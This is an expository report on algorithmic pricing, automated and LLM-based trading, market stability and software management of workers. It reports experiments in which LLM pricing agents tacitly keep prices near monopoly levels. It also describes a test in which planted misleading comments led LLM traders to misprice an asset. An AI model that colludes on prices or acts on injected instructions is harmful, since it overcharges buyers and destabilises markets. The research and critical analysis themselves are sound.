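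Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins, but not at stations with a local monopoly. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The published abstract gives no percentages, but the earlier Assad working paper put the increase at 9% for stations with local competition and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28% increase is just under 3 cents.

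Two-station markets are especially useful for ruling out other explanations. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better or saving labour, it should also have raised them for monopolists and for stations whose only rival priced by hand. It raised margins only when both stations had it, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. The study can't show whether the programs learned to retaliate, matched each other quickly or did something else. Which stations adopted the software is also a guess, though a well-founded one, and some of the breaks may have had other causes.

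### Language models that set prices

LLM agents can set prices without long training first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their set-up. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds, and wrote itself notes for the next round. It could not communicate with its rival and did not know the formula for demand. It was told to maximise long-run profit, and its instructions did not mention collusion.

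Fish and her colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that a lower price can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both but were much higher under the first, where profits were often close to a monopolist's.

The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected pricing, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes and reran the next step. The agent then chose a higher price.

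Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set of instructions and 29% with the second. The difference between the instructions therefore seems to hold across models, but the amount of overcharging depends on the model.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied what happens when sellers differ. They told some agents to consider long-term profits and others to consider only current profits, and they gave some agents less access to rivals' past prices.

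| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted LLM agents | about 0% |
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices and one with less | 7% |
| One patient LLM agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient LLM agent | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
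| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the petrol station example. An impatient seller undercuts its rival, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. The exceptions are the rise when a third seller was added and the lack of effect from model size. When the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

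Buyers are not necessarily safe when each seller uses a different company's model. Lee tested inexpensive models from four providers in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same provider's model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini agents 72%, and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than these uniform ones, although the market with one agent from each provider was.

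Even the same kind of model can produce high or competitive prices, depending on the setup. Bichler and colleagues used LLM agents in their market for identical goods, where competition should push prices almost down to cost. When the agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a single price each round, they kept prices high. When they saw a summary of their own past profits and chose a probability for each possible price, which a program then used for the next 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level.

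The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. Still, a regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the arrangements, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

High prices also don't prove that the agents are colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Q-learning programs responded by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as the first seller had, which made the original cut unprofitable. (In a simulated trading market, by contrast, Q-learners held back because of a learning error.) Among nine LLM pricing agents that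 had not been specially trained or told to punish, only one punished a price cut.

Some of the other agents set high prices because their decisions were tied to particular numbers. Multiplying every amount of money by 10, as if the currency had changed, should make no real difference, but it changed these agents' prices relative to the competitive level. A rival could profit by undercutting such an agent, so its high prices may not last. Until then, buyers pay those prices whatever the cause, but the remedy may be better software rather than an antitrust case.

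### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments have two to five sellers, one product each, and costs and demand that never change. No new competitor enters, no customer negotiates or stocks up during a sale, and no manager overrides the program. Real sellers may also change their software or instructions when a competitor takes their customers. Most of these omissions probably make high prices look easier to sustain than they are. Others make them look harder to sustain, such as leaving out firms' ability to talk to each other or deliberately buy the same software.

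Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied one omission mathematically. In their model, *N* sellers have no costs, the cheapest gets every sale, and the highest possible price is 1. The AI agents keep prices high in equilibrium until one seller goes back to setting prices by hand. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit and now learns reasonably well from experience, the average market price falls to at most about

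(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

The limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.60 for four and 0.33 for ten. One independent seller can therefore help buyers a great deal in a large market but may do little in a small one, such as two petrol stations on a rural road. But if the AI agents can tell who has switched and adapt, prices can stay high in a market of any size.

### The law on shared pricing software

American law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, under the per se rule. For most other arrangements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Shared pricing software is hard to place in either category. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the RealPage litigation accepted that landlords had coordinated on pricing but applied the rule of reason. It noted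 that they had joined at different times, had not communicated directly or handed over all their decisions, and had no way to enforce the scheme.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim list the main terms of the settlement proposed in November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public information when its software recommends rents, and it must remove features that limit price decreases. It must also avoid discussions based on non-public data at its user meetings. Greystar, the country's largest property manager, had agreed to settle that August. Cases by state attorneys general and against other software companies continued.

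Some states have passed their own laws. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, and California extended its antitrust law to cover shared pricing algorithms in any industry when they are used to restrain trade.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the settlement or these laws have affected rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, and any effect would take time to appear because many leases last a year or more. Their results do give one reason to doubt the focus on private data. The Justice Department said that LRO did not need the same type or quantity of competitors' private data as YieldStar, yet the test favoured joint profit maximisation for LRO's users as well. If that finding is right, landlords who share a program could charge more than competing landlords would, even after the program stops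 using their rivals' private data.

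## Does automated trading make financial markets more stable?

Software has traded against other software in financial markets for decades. Algorithms' share of American stock trading rose from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later, according to *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008). Exchanges record every order, so the evidence is unusually detailed, but most of it comes from ordinary days, and stability depends on how markets behave on the worst days.

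### Cheaper trading

A market is liquid if people can trade quickly and close to the current price. Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices is called the spread, and an investor effectively pays half of it on each trade.

Bid-ask spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but algorithms may have gone where trading was already cheap. To separate cause from effect, Hendershott and colleagues used a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until then, clerks had entered the best available prices by hand. The exchange automated this for six stocks in January, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest in May. This let the researchers compare stocks that had automatic quotes with stocks that did not yet have them. In the most active stocks, electronic messages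 rose by about 50%, a sign that algorithms were trading more.

For the largest stocks, the half-spread that investors actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade, which adds up to a large saving across a whole exchange. Market makers also earned more, because they lost less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that algorithms withdrew outdated prices faster than people did. They found no significant effect on small stocks, perhaps because most of those switched at the end. Share prices were rising at the time, so the study can't show what algorithms do in a crash.

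### The race for speed

Speed also lets traders take advantage of outdated prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in an index fund at $100.00, and a jump in the futures market makes them worth $100.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine other firms try to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, the market maker loses 5 cents a share on news that everyone saw at once. It has to widen its spread to cover such losses, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

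Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. They studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. According to the Richmond Fed, the median gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011 as firms spent heavily on speed, but the profit from exploiting a gap stayed the same.

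The total cost is hard to measure because ordinary exchange data leave out the firms that lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders and cancellations. According to the NBER, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues found that trading firms raced to act first on the same quoted price 537 times a day in the average FTSE 100 share. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The study put the cost of races at 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42p on £10,000, and estimated that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Its worldwide figure of about $5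 billion a year is much less certain, because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data. Aquilina and colleagues also accept that electronic trading has lowered costs overall, and that races offset part of this saving.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. The rest of the time, firms that wanted an outdated offer would have to outbid each other. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, they argue from theory that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely.

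### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures are from the summary of *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as reprinted on the blog Can Turtles Fly.

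Traders were nervous about Greek debt, and buyers were already becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the extracts in TraderPlanet. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

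The algorithm used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its sales target for the next minute would be 900. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, even though no lasting buyer had appeared. This is roughly what happened. CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, bought at first and then resold, and that the algorithm sold faster as volume rose. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

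Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, and so did not start the crash. But these traders would not hold $4 billion of contracts until calmer buyers arrived. Their habit of reselling quickly, which does little harm on a normal day, helped to amplify the fall.

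CME, which runs the E-Mini market, objected to the emphasis on one order, noting that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the order ran (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). This is a weak defence, because much of that volume came from traders who bought and resold within seconds, while the fund company was a net seller throughout. CME also said that the market was already falling, which is a stronger argument. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. These orders made selling pressure look greater than it was. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

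The fall then spread from futures to shares as traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching stocks. Many firms' programs automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. This protected each firm from trading on bad data, but it removed buyers from the market all at once. Protective equipment in Spain similarly disconnected generators when the grid needed them. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids of a penny, and some buy orders met offers of $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points.

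At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when a price moves by a set amount. American exchanges introduced market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987. In 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash didn't quite reach. Regulators later lowered it to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, with a 15-minute halt, and added price limits for individual shares.

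The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 is the best case for rules that halt trading. It broke a loop in which selling raised trading volume, which led to more selling, and it gave traders time to see that the futures had become cheap. However, one episode can't show how prices would have moved without the pause.

A halt can also cause selling. If investors fear that they won't be able to sell after a 5% fall, they have a reason to sell at 4%, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the second time trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the breaker. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to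 sell as soon as trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, although the market was already weak, which may also have contributed to the selling.

The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. But the industry was judging its own rules, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12% down, well below the level that had triggered the halt. Halting one share can also make it harder to price funds that hold it, as happened on 24 August 2015, when exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts on individual stocks and funds.

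A short pause in trading can plausibly stop a fall caused by missing buyers or faulty programs. It is much less likely to stop a fall caused by bad news, since the news will be just as bad when trading resumes.

### When errors don't cancel

The Flash Crash began with one unusual order, but programs can also move a market by making the same mistake. Suppose *N* traders each misjudge a share's value by an error with variance *σ*², and *ρ* is the average correlation between any two traders' errors. The variance of their average error is

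(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't depend on *N*. If *ρ* is 0, the errors cancel, like those of the 500 independent shop managers described earlier. If *ρ* is 1, adding traders doesn't reduce the overall error.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated these quantities for LLMs in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market that varied in recent price trends, volatility, analysts' views and how far the price was from the share's true value. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models they averaged, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.48.

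| Number of traders | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with *ρ* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

However large the group, it is only about as good at cancelling errors as two independent traders.

Pairs of more capable models, as measured by their average score on general tests that were not about trading, also tended to trade more alike. Having the same developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues call this a capability paradox, because better individual models could make a worse system. If they are right, buying models from several companies would give less protection than it seems to.

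This part of the study offers only suggestive evidence. Its 21 pairs come from just seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. The researchers removed only the response to the price gap from each trade, so two models that sensibly reacted to the same analysts' views would also count as correlated, though such agreement isn't necessarily an error.

The researchers then simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. As LLMs replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value with all three models tested. When all the traders were LLMs, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because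 it traded more cautiously when the price was wrong. Random traders are easy to beat, especially for LLMs that received an estimate of the true value.

In a further test, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that this estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets made up only of LLMs, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders. This happened because, when the true value jumped to 120, an agent that cut the estimate by a quarter arrived at 90 and sold at a price of 100 when it should have bought. Only 42% of Sonnet's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

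A market in which everyone reads the same falsehood is an extreme case, and the agents' responses to the comments partly reflected whether they follow instructions. The simulation had only one asset and a fixed rule for how trades moved its price. Ross and colleagues ran each set-up five times in the first test and three in the second. The results show that shared information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but they don't show how often this would happen in a real market.

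### Shared views and shared rules

Identical rules for cutting risk may be more dangerous than identical opinions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that by October 1987 investors had placed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a set of formulas that sold as prices fell. On 19 October, the Dow fell by 22.6%. People still carried out much of the selling that the formulas called for, so a common formula can destabilise a market without fast computers.

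A modern equivalent is a volatility target. A fund that wants its value to move by about £1 million on a typical day can hold £100 million of shares if they move by 1% a day. If the shares start to move by 1.25% a day, the fund can hold only £80 million and has to sell £20 million. One fund can do this easily, but if 50 similar funds sell £1 billion together, volatility rises further and they have to sell more.

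Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Extreme losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with agents that ran automatic risk checks every day as with advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client about once a month. Spreading clients across more model providers had almost no effect on these losses. Shared views mostly moved money from one stock to another, whereas shared risk rules moved everyone from stocks into cash. The simulation by Ross and colleagues can't show this difference because its market has only one asset.

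Kohli varied the settings of the risk rules between agents, spread trades over several days, and limited how much the agents could trade in a stressed market. Together, these changes cut the extreme losses by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. But concentration still mattered if someone corrupted a provider's model, which did about 5.7 times as much damage at today's concentration as in a diversified market.

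Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue instead, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, that monitoring can't remove the risk from a shared model and that firms should limit their dependence on any one model in advance. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. Their proofs concern harm that nobody can reverse or intercept in time, which fits a payment to a thief better than a mispriced trade, because an exchange can sometimes cancel a trade. Their numbers are illustrative and Kohli's come from a simulation, so neither set is enough to establish how much diversity a real market needs.

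Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, show in theory that trading agents that interpret market data in similar ways can make different forecasts in calm periods but converge under stress. A regulator that measured only their everyday trades could miss this risk.

In Meng and Chen's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, 2026), similar signals make prices more volatile, but they multiply large losses only if prices also feed back into the values that the AI predicts, a form of the performative prediction described earlier. If *r* is the strength of the whole feedback loop, losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate *r* at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make losses 18% to 54% larger. However, they infer the use of AI partly from how similar investors' holdings have become, and similar holdings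 can have many other causes.

### Risk models as rules, and faster crises

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that a risk model breaks down once regulators use it as a rule, a version of Goodhart's law. A bank estimates its risk from a period when other banks bought and sold for their own reasons. If regulators then require every bank to sell when the model shows danger, the banks sell together, and the old data no longer describe the market. Kohli cites later work by Danielsson and others in which such uniform limits make prices more volatile.

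Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have extended the argument to AI. They expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each bank's software must either hold the bank's assets or sell them before other banks sell theirs. If it predicts that the others will hold, it can safely hold too, and the shock may pass with little damage. If it predicts that they will sell, waiting is costly, so all the banks may sell almost at once. AI could therefore make small crises rarer and severe ones worse.

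This argument is theoretical, but runs by human depositors are already fast. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. A central bank that needs a weekend to arrange a rescue would be even less likely to act in time if the selling were automated. It could prepare by agreeing in advance when it will lend.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

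Prices can be stable even in an unhealthy market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that had private information about an asset and used reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. An informed trader that buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals its private information. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less than competitors normally would, which increased their profits.

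The simulated trading programs learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively, much like the pricing programs in goods markets. When prices were noisy, bad luck early on made aggressive trading look unprofitable, so the programs stopped trying it. A regulator looking for retaliation would miss the second behavior because it involves no threat. In both cases, prices contained less information and the market became less liquid. Nobody has shown that real trading programs behave like this.

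### How exposed are markets today?

Official bodies have described these risks in more detail than they have measured them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the regulators of large economies, warned in November 2024 about dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data. Ross and colleagues note that an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board said in December that institutions using similar models could behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

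The Bank of England survey described earlier found very few fully autonomous uses of AI, but it also suggests that suppliers are concentrated. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named. According to figures Kohli cites, three providers received 88% of business spending on AI models in 2025. That spending covers all industries and includes uses that add no risk of correlated trading, such as a bank summarising documents.

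The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Some AI-driven funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020, which could be a sign of herding. But these funds are a small part of the market, and faster trading doesn't show that they all sold the same shares. To find out, regulators would need to know which models the funds use and compare the funds' trades on the market's worst days.

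## What happens to workers and their skills when software manages the work?

Workers tire, learn and sometimes quit, while a share or a pallet of stock stays the same however a program handles it. Algorithmic management can therefore change the workforce it depends on without affecting the quantities it measures.

The OECD survey described earlier covers 15 uses of such software, grouped into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. In the four European countries, an average of 69% of managers said their firms used software to instruct workers, 67% to monitor them and 35% to evaluate them. In the United States, all three figures were around 90%. According to CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, software sets the schedules of one in four EU workers and assigns tasks to one in five.

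### How software schedules and scores work

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a typical retailer draws up its schedules. Software takes a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week the previous year, adjusts for trends and the weather, and converts the result into hours of labour. At $125 of sales per hour of labour, the average in the study's stores, a forecast of $50,000 would give a store 400 hours for the week. The software gives full-time staff their hours first and spreads the rest among part-time staff who have said they are available.

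This scheduling method counts wages, forecast sales and availability. It leaves out differences in skill, sales lost because nobody was free to find the right size, the time managers spend correcting the schedule, and the cost of replacing people who quit over erratic shifts. The forecast can also hide the sales lost to understaffing. If thin staffing reduces a store's sales by 4%, next year's forecast starts from the lower figure, and the store gets even fewer staff hours.

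In warehouses, software can set the pace of work too. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, describes Amazon's system, which tracks how many items workers handle per hour, how long each task takes and how long they are idle. In jobs with hourly targets, the system ranks workers and automatically sends disciplinary write-ups to the slowest 5%. Someone is always in the slowest 5%, however fast the group works, so the ranking can't show that the pace is too high. In 2020, Amazon spared workers these write-ups if they reached at least half the expected rate, but the committee did not know whether this still applied. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the staff at each site achieve.

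CEPS argues that firms focus on speed, throughput and cost partly because these are easy to measure, and that software could also take workers' interests into account. For example, scheduling software could minimise wages plus a penalty for each change to a worker's usual shift. The penalty is hard to set because a firm rarely knows how much unstable schedules cost it.

### The Gap experiment

An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap measured some of that cost. After a pretest in three San Francisco stores in 2015, Gap required managers in all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and ended on-call shifts, which managers had been able to cancel a few hours before the start. The experiment tested what happened when some stores went further.

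It covered 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 25 of them to make five further changes or to carry on as before. The three pretest stores stayed in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treated stores and 9 controls. The treated stores were to:

- standardise the times at which shifts started and ended
- give each worker similar shifts from week to week
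- offer a core group of part-time staff at least 20 hours a week, though without a firm guarantee
- let workers swap shifts through an app without asking a manager
- add staff at times when the data suggested that the store was losing sales, which applied to 13 of the 19 stores

Gap kept its scheduling software running in every store, but managers who made the changes usually overrode part or all of its schedule. Even so, schedules became only modestly more stable.

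| Measure | Without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 46% | 41% |
| Chance of a shift at the same time of day, in the best quarter | 62% | 66% |
| Part-time staff who could easily predict their weekly hours | 63% | 71% |
| Staff who had a say in which days they worked | 66% | 75% |

The effect on business was larger. Williams and colleagues reported in 2018 that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. The peer-reviewed version, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. These later figures compare stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers made all the changes. Equitable Growth, a research organisation that helped fund the study, gives a productivity gain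 of 16.4% after adjusting for how far each store complied, but this estimate needs more assumptions.

Sales rose and labour fell when the software's schedules were overridden, which suggests that the pursuit of low labour costs had been harming the stores' own results. The multitask model described earlier predicts this kind of harm when a firm rewards only what it can measure. Gap measured payroll hours closely and sent the whole district emails that highlighted in red any store over its budget.

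The researchers also found reasons for the gain. In the treated stores, a larger share of visitors bought something, and each buyer bought more. The stores kept more of their experienced staff, although overall turnover didn't change. Workers with regular start times caught the same bus each day and arrived late less often. One manager spent an hour and a half a week on scheduling, down from three or four hours.

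Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which moved promotions, announced visits at short notice and misjudged deliveries. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. A better scheduling program couldn't have removed this instability, because other departments caused it.

The 2018 report valued the extra sales at $2.9 million over 35 weeks, while the additional staff cost $31,200. The sales figure is revenue, not profit, and using the lower 2022 estimate would roughly halve it. The experiment also changed five things at once in a small number of stores whose managers had volunteered, so it can't show which change mattered most. The average worker got no more hours, although about half of the part-time staff wanted more.

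### What managers report

Sixty percent of the managers in the OECD survey said algorithmic management improved their decisions, mostly because it gave them more information, speed and autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of those using it also had at least one concern. The most common concerns were unclear responsibility for a wrong decision (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%).

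These answers are compatible, since a tool can help a manager and still harm the people being managed. But they are opinions, and the survey didn't include workers. Thomas Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) provides a direct measurement from American trucking. He estimated that on-board computers, which let dispatchers see where trucks were and reassign them, raised the use of capacity by 13% among trucks that had the advanced version. Fuller trucks on return journeys are a real saving and don't require anyone to drive faster.

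### Speed and injuries at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse workers have much less freedom to ignore their software than Gap's managers, who could override theirs. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses in each of the past seven years. The second gap is larger mainly because the industry average includes Amazon.

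Amazon prefers a comparison with warehouse employers of more than 1,000 people, because the buildings in that comparison average 1,400 workers. It also points out that its courier and delivery sites had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023, compared with 9.7 for that industry. Neither comparison isolates the effect of software, because warehouses differ in what they handle and how carefully they record injuries.

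An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria examined why injury rates had fallen by 40% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The team tested 42 possible factors using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. During that period, Amazon had stopped automatically writing up workers for slow work and had given them more time off. The team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and 15 more hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

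The team asked to keep the pause on write-ups, but senior leaders refused. They wanted proposals that would not harm productivity or on-time delivery. The team then looked for the fastest pace that would not increase injuries. For one picking job, it calculated that the rate could rise from 282 items an hour to 341, but only with full staffing and over 600% more unpaid time off. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the proposal.

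Amazon replied that its own economists had found Project Soteria flawed and that it had never used the study. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington ruled that the state's labour department had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal. Amazon also said that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% and injuries causing lost work time fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster.

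Project Soteria's findings could have other explanations. A worker with a sore back may slow down, receive a write-up and then report the injury. Workers with more time off may recover at home without reporting an injury. The pandemic also changed many other things. The committee relied heavily on interviews with 135 workers, who may not have been typical, but Amazon gave it only 285 documents.

Amazon's main argument doesn't rebut the charge that pressure for speed injures its workers. The company says it delivers faster by moving goods closer to customers and removing steps. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast each worker has to move, and they can improve while a punishing pace still causes injuries. The evidence supports a link between pressure for speed and injury at Amazon, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. To measure it, the company could suspend write-ups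 at randomly chosen sites and have outsiders count the injuries.

Software can also make the same job safer. Amazon says its programs now direct workers to pick and store goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height where possible, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers only part of algorithmic management, because many of the tools don't use AI. Since February 2025, it has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions. It classes as high-risk any AI that helps to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate workers, or that assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers about such a system and assign a competent person to oversee it.

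These duties were due to begin in August 2026. A law that entered into force in July postponed the high-risk rules, and those for workplace systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

People who find work through an app, such as couriers, will get protection sooner. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive applies to automated systems with or without AI, and requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Other workers already have a right under EU data protection law, with exceptions, to contest important decisions made solely by software. In December 2025, CEPS reported that EU officials were assessing whether algorithmic management needed further rules. CEPS argued that workers should help choose what the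 software optimises before an employer buys it.

### The ironies of automation

Laws that require human oversight assume that the person in charge still knows how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this may not be true. Designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. In an automated plant, the remaining tasks are mostly to watch the controller and take over when it fails.

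Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and five shifts of operators, so that without automation each shift corrects about 40. If software then handles all but the two hardest each year, each shift acts on average only once every two and a half years. The operators lose nearly all their practice, and the cases left to them need more skill than the average case did before. Operators may also have to work out what the software was doing before it failed.

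Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the job by hand, but the next generation won't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. Simulators and regular turns at manual control help, though no one can simulate an unforeseen fault.

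### Does the skill really fade?

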